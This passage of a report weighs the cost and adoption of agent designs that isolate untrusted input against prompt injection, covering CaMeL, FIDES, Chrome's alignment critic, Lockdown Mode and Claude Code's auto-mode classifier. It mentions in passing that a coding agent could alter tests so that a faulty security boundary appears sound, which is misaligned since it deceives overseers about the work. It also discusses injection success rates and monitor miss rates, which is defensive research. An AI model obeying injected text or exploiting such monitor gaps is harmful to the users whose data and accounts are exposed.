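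The next table varies the time to build the system and the share of tasks lost. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL lost slightly more than 30 percentage points and AgentSys lost none, so the range of losses is realistic, at least for an older model.

| Tasks lost | 100 days to build | 200 days to build | 400 days to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $13,900 | $17,200 | $23,900 |
| 5 percentage points | $21,900 | $25,200 | $31,900 |
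| 30 percentage points | $71,900 | $75,200 | $81,900 |

Lost tasks affect the monthly cost more than build time does. Taking four times as long to build the system adds $10,000 a month, whereas raising the utility loss from 1 to 30 percentage points adds $58,000. Each point adds $2,000 a month, the same as 60 days of building. A team would therefore do better to spend time measuring utility on its own requests than refining its estimate of the build time.

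For a small agent that handles 5,000 requests a month, however, the total would be about $10,600, and all but $770 of it would go to building and policy upkeep. A company with such an agent should look for a design that is quick to build and needs few policies, even if the agent completes fewer tasks.

The choice of design can also greatly change the model cost. In Wen and colleagues' test, CaMeL used 7.4 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, the extra model use would cost $32,000 a month instead of $4,250, which is more than the entire original estimate.

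### Whether coding agents make the rewrite cheap

Coding agents can now write much of the software that a redesign needs. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, argue that this could revive security techniques that used to take too much labour. One of their 16 case studies covers adding security code throughout an existing program, such as splitting the program so that its secrets stay in protected parts, or marking the points where an information-flow system may release data. Developers have usually done this by hand, as in the long-running project to sandbox parts of Firefox. The work requires people who understand both the program and the security technique, and a solution for one codebase rarely fits another.

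Ciocarlie and colleagues expect coding agents to read the source code and propose where the additions should go, which could replace months of manual work. This is plausible, and finding every tool with a side effect is a similar task. But they base their argument on what agents can do, not on measurements from a completed project. A redesign also involves writing code, deciding on policies and checking that the boundaries hold, and their argument does not apply equally to all three.

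Writing code is the easiest of these to automate. GPT-5 wrote the programs that *Evolution Under Fire* searched through, including the one that did best in its comparison. Two matched searches, with a budget of 128 further rewrites, produced only 37 and 38 programs that kept enough utility to qualify. Models did all the work, and most of the computation went into evaluating the code. Running the tests used the most tokens, followed by diagnosing failures, and writing the new code used far fewer than either.

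Policies are harder to automate because no test can establish what a company wants to allow. If the logs show that the assistant has emailed existing suppliers without asking, a coding agent can draft a rule that allows this, but someone responsible for the data has to decide whether it should continue. Ciocarlie and colleagues suggest that agents could observe a program and write its access rules, since operators often turn off rules that are too complicated to adapt. That would save a lot of drafting, but rules based on past behaviour may preserve access that was already too broad.

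Checking the boundaries falls in between. Ciocarlie and colleagues note that an exploit is hard to write but easy to check, so an agent can keep trying until one works. A team can use this by having a coding agent attack the new system overnight, with planted secrets to show when an attack has succeeded. A successful attack proves there is a fault, but a night without one is much weaker evidence that the boundaries hold, because a better attacker might still get through. A person therefore has to review the code that enforces the separation, which is a good reason to keep that code small and apart from the rest of the 6,000 lines.

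If coding agents wrote the core for nothing, the company in the worked estimate would save 60 days of work, or $2,000 a month, which is 8% of the total. It would lose that saving if the new agent's task completion rate were one percentage point lower. If coding agents also halved the time for tools, approval screens, logs and tests, the saving would reach about $3,800 a month, or 15%. For the agent with 5,000 requests a month, the same saving would be 36% of the total, so coding agents could make a redesign worthwhile for small deployments that could not otherwise afford one.

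A coding agent that does this work needs limits too, because it reads issue reports and third-party code that may contain injections. It could also easily make a faulty boundary appear sound by changing the test. In *Evolution Under Fire*, the model that wrote the programs could not alter the benchmark, the scoring or the recorded results. A company can do the same by keeping its acceptance tests and policies in a repository that the coding agent cannot write to.

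## What holds back adoption

Many companies would not deploy a redesigned agent even if coding agents wrote its core for free. As of late 2026, the large agent makers have put parts of these designs into their products, but mostly as options or extra checks around an ordinary agent loop.

### What the makers have deployed

Google's agent in the Chrome browser borrows from the research most openly. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the agent's planner reads web pages, so an injection can reach it. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then approves or rejects each action. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no raw page content. The dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design. Unlike CaMeL, which isolates the planner, Google isolates the model that checks the planner's actions, so the critic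 is an add-on defence that uses an isolated model.

Chrome's design also restricts the agent to listed sites, with one list of sites it may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A component with no access to web content decides which sites to add. The first version tracked only the second list because Google wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks before tuning them.

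OpenAI instead offers Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits browsing to cached pages and limits or turns off features such as agent mode, live connectors and file downloads (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). It reached business customers in February 2026 and personal accounts in June. OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users.

Anthropic has moved towards automated review. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each tool call and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and Anthropic announced in October that most Claude apps would follow.

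Microsoft has come closest to shipping one of the research designs. According to its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), developers can turn on FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework, where it is still experimental. It hides untrusted tool results from the planner by default. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* adds that GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has similar label checks behind an experimental flag, but they cover only selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server.

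A sandbox around the agent is much more common than separation inside it. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found working equivalents for 11 and no counterpart for 65. One of the missing mechanisms is a privilege boundary between the user's instructions and untrusted text. Its absence is more informative than the total, because an agent may not need every mechanism in a textbook.

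Companies that build their own agents also rely on simpler limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey responses about 86 systems in production or pilot use. The teams' safeguards included read-only access, sandboxes, interfaces that hide production systems, and human approval. Sixteen of the 20 had fixed workflows, in which a developer sets the order of the tasks. Fixing the order gives some of the protection of a plan written in advance, but a document can still mislead the model within a task. The study ended in November 2025 and drew partly on the researchers' own contacts, so it is a rough guide to current practice.

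IsolateGPT is available to developers, but there is little sign of commercial use. Miller reports in *Traditional computer security principles can help develop secure agentic systems* that IsolateGPT's creators worked with LlamaIndex to offer it as a Llama Pack, a ready-made package for that framework. The source code is in a public repository called SecGPT. Miller names no company that uses IsolateGPT, and quotes Umar Iqbal, one of its creators, describing it as a way to help researchers understand what isolation can do.

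### Customers of hosted agents cannot change the loop

A company that buys a finished assistant has to accept the maker's architecture. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five closed-source commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In tests in May and June 2026, the commercial agents tended either to ask the user often or to leave decisions to a model that the user could barely control.

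Some settings gave less control than they appeared to. Under Claude's "Needs approval" setting, for example, the agent created an email draft without asking. The only other options were to always allow the tool or to block it. In ChatGPT's agent mode, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser, which could open Gmail even though ChatGPT needed permission to do so in an ordinary chat.

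Customers can still control what the agent connects to. For example, ChatGPT workspace administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available in Lockdown Mode. This is a blunt measure, but it prevents injected instructions from using the tools that have been removed.

A company can also build its own agent. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had written their own agent loop, partly because it was simple and partly to fit their internal systems. Dependence on the vendor is therefore mainly a problem for buyers of general office assistants, who have to ask the vendor for separation or choose another product.

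### Many tools return free text

Typed values make isolation much easier to enforce, but many tools return ordinary sentences. Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers, but for each tool a developer has to specify the output format, write a function that works out the labels of the result, and write or choose a policy. The assistant with 40 tools in the earlier cost estimate would need 120 of these items.

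Browser agents have an additional problem, because their tools are clicks and keystrokes. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES assume tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email". They describe ceLLMate, which instead applies its rules to the web requests the clicks produce. This makes the rules easier to write but relies on information from website developers.

A model could try to infer what each tool does from its description. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 100 MCP tools. The model correctly identified the main action for 90.0% of them, but the complete set of actions for only 69.0%. The test deliberately included difficult tools, so the score might be higher on a typical set. But it also assumed that the descriptions were accurate, and nobody centrally checks the descriptions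 of MCP tools.

A label can be useful even if no software understands the text. GitHub's MCP server can now label an entire result by its source. It marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Every customer can use these labels without writing a parser.

Such labels are crude. A private repository may contain a bug report that an employee copied from an outsider, and GitHub's server would label that text trusted. The example code in Microsoft's announcement labels every issue untrusted, which is safer but blocks more actions.

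Missing labels are more dangerous than crude ones. Agent Framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so if a developer forgets a label, the agent still works but has a gap in its protection. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would cause more refusals, but developers would notice the missing label.

### Someone has to write and maintain the policies

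An agent's permissions are hard to list in advance because its purpose changes with every request, whereas the developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different policy, and its context may already contain untrusted text. Clearing the context would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

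Even a sandbox needs upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

Asking users to write the rules did not work well in Yan's study of 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second left the decisions to a model. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

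The group that set rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the people who judged each action and 14.5 points less than the model. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. Users approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

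Existing access rights can supply part of a policy without anyone writing new rules. Microsoft describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to reply to his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not allowed to know the figures yet, has asked about them. Only Alex may read both emails, so once the agent has read them, it cannot send the reply to Marco without asking. It could if Priya had copied Marco into her email. The method depends on the access lists being right. If a folder is open to the whole company by mistake, the agent may share its contents just as widely.

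Research has not solved the rest of the problem, so product makers have no finished solution to adopt. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, 12 reduce the work of setting policies, 11 base their policies on formal methods and 12 enforce them deterministically, but none fully does all three.

### Users approve by habit

Many isolation designs ask the user to decide difficult cases, which helps only if the user reads the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so that figure alone does not show that users are careless.

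In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and adding the testers' review would have blocked only six more.

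These are Anthropic's own figures, published to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful. Even so, a refusal rate this low is a serious problem for any design that relies on permission dialogs. In IsolateGPT's security test, 7.6% of attacks reached a dialog. If users refused 13.6% of those, about 6.6% of all attacks would succeed. IsolateGPT's dialogs carry warnings, however, so users might refuse more often.

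Many people avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to keep working, so a system that learns from past approvals may draw the wrong conclusions from them.

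People can review more carefully when the question is easier to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality, but they show that users do not approve everything automatically. In Yan's study, the people who judged each action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, a figure derived from the reported differences. They considered only 18 requests, each about an everyday action.

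Information-flow control could make approvals easier by asking the user only when an action breaks a rule, and by showing who would gain access to the data. But fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In Yan's study, the group with rules received fewer prompts than the group that judged every action, but approved a larger share of the excessive actions. Designers need to test both how often the system asks and whether people refuse harmful requests.

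### New releases break custom loops

Agents depend on models that change often. Pan and colleagues found that prompts, loops and tests come to fit one model's behaviour, and that a newer model can break them. For this reason, one team kept an old model running alongside its replacement. An isolated agent may need more adjustment when its model changes, because the new planner also has to write valid programs or use hidden variables correctly.

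Security tests go out of date quickly too. A comparison that Anthropic commissioned used the latest public versions of Claude Code and Codex as of 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results on 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of the automatic reviewer in Codex.

A well-designed boundary should survive these changes better than the rest of the agent. A label check, for example, makes the same decision no matter which model proposed the call. A new model may complete fewer tasks, but it cannot remove the check.

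A framework can also take over much of the upkeep. Microsoft built FIDES as middleware, code that runs before and after each tool call, and says developers can add it later without changing their tools. But FIDES is still experimental and its interface may change, which weakens this argument for now. Teams also told Pan and colleagues that outside frameworks could be inflexible or break company rules on external software, and two had moved from a framework to their own code.

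### Buyers notice failed tasks more than stopped attacks

Users notice when an agent refuses a task but may see no sign that an attack was blocked. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 80% of teams with deployed agents wanted higher productivity and only 12% wanted to reduce risk. The teams that the researchers interviewed put quality and correctness before security, although 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark, so many buyers probably could not measure a gain in security.

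Vendors have an incentive to promote productivity over security. Anthropic advertises that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more proposed code changes. Those customers may have been more productive anyway, but the figure is easier to sell than a guarantee about an attack that has not happened. A design that stops more attacks but refuses some ordinary requests is harder to sell. None of the defences Wang and colleagues tested combined strong security, high utility and low delay.

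Delay may be the least important of these objections. Two thirds of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed could take minutes or longer to respond, often because they worked in the background. An isolated agent that takes twice as long could still suit many of these jobs, but doubling the failure rate would make it unsuitable.

Vendors can also make protection easier to see by publishing independent tests that cover both attacks and ordinary tasks, and by giving customers a record of each blocked call. Microsoft presents information-flow control partly as a way to let agents work with fewer interruptions, a benefit buyers would notice every day.

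### When an add-on or a sandbox is enough

Some agents do not need a redesign. Microsoft advises developers to stay with plain tool calling if the agent has no privileged tools, or if all its inputs come from one trusted source and its outputs go to one trusted destination. For example, an assistant that answers questions from the staff handbook can give a wrong answer, but it cannot send anyone's tax documents. A sandbox is enough for a script that only converts one spreadsheet.

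Recent models have also made ordinary agents harder to attack. In the comparison commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex with automatic review. A company whose agent can do only limited damage could reasonably decide that a rate near zero is good enough.

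The result is limited evidence for auto mode because attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time (about two in 2,160 attempts) without it or any other added safeguard. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the models. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so none were adapted to the defences under test. Because the repeated attempts were not independent, the earlier 3/n rule should be applied to the 72 separate scenarios. With no successes against auto mode, it gives an upper limit of about 4% for attacks like these.

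In another test, auto mode missed some of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic then used some of the attacks to improve the classifier, and the classifier's overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so ordinary use should produce fewer misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

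The argument for using an add-on instead of rebuilding the agent is strongest where a company can undo or tolerate an occasional failure, and weaker where the agent reads strangers' emails and can make payments.

### What a platform maker could fix for everyone

The makers of models, frameworks and popular tools could remove several of these barriers so that each customer doesn't have to repeat the work. Labels are the clearest example, because if GitHub correctly labels the results from its server, every compatible agent can use the labels. Microsoft puts its labels in an existing MCP metadata field, so agents that don't support them keep working. It plans to develop a proposal for the standard with the MCP community.

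| Barrier | What a platform maker could do | What each deployer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed agent loops | Offer a separated mode that administrators can turn on | Choose which apps and accounts to connect |
| Free-text tools | Standardise labels and treat unlabelled tools as untrusted | Label internal tools and data |
| Policy upkeep | Supply cautious defaults and use existing access rights | Correct those rights and decide which actions need stricter rules |
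| Approval by habit | Ask less often and show the source and recipient of the data | Decide who reviews important actions and give them time to do it |
| Frequent releases | Maintain the enforcement code and test it with each new model | Test its own tasks before upgrading |
| Invisible protection | Publish independent tests of security and utility | Judge what a successful attack or a failed task would cost |

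Defaults matter especially for small companies, which may have nobody to write policies. A framework that hides untrusted text unless the developer chooses otherwise would protect many agents whose developers have never heard of CaMeL or FIDES. However, a platform maker cannot know whether a company's price list is public or secret, or which new supplier an employee intends to pay.
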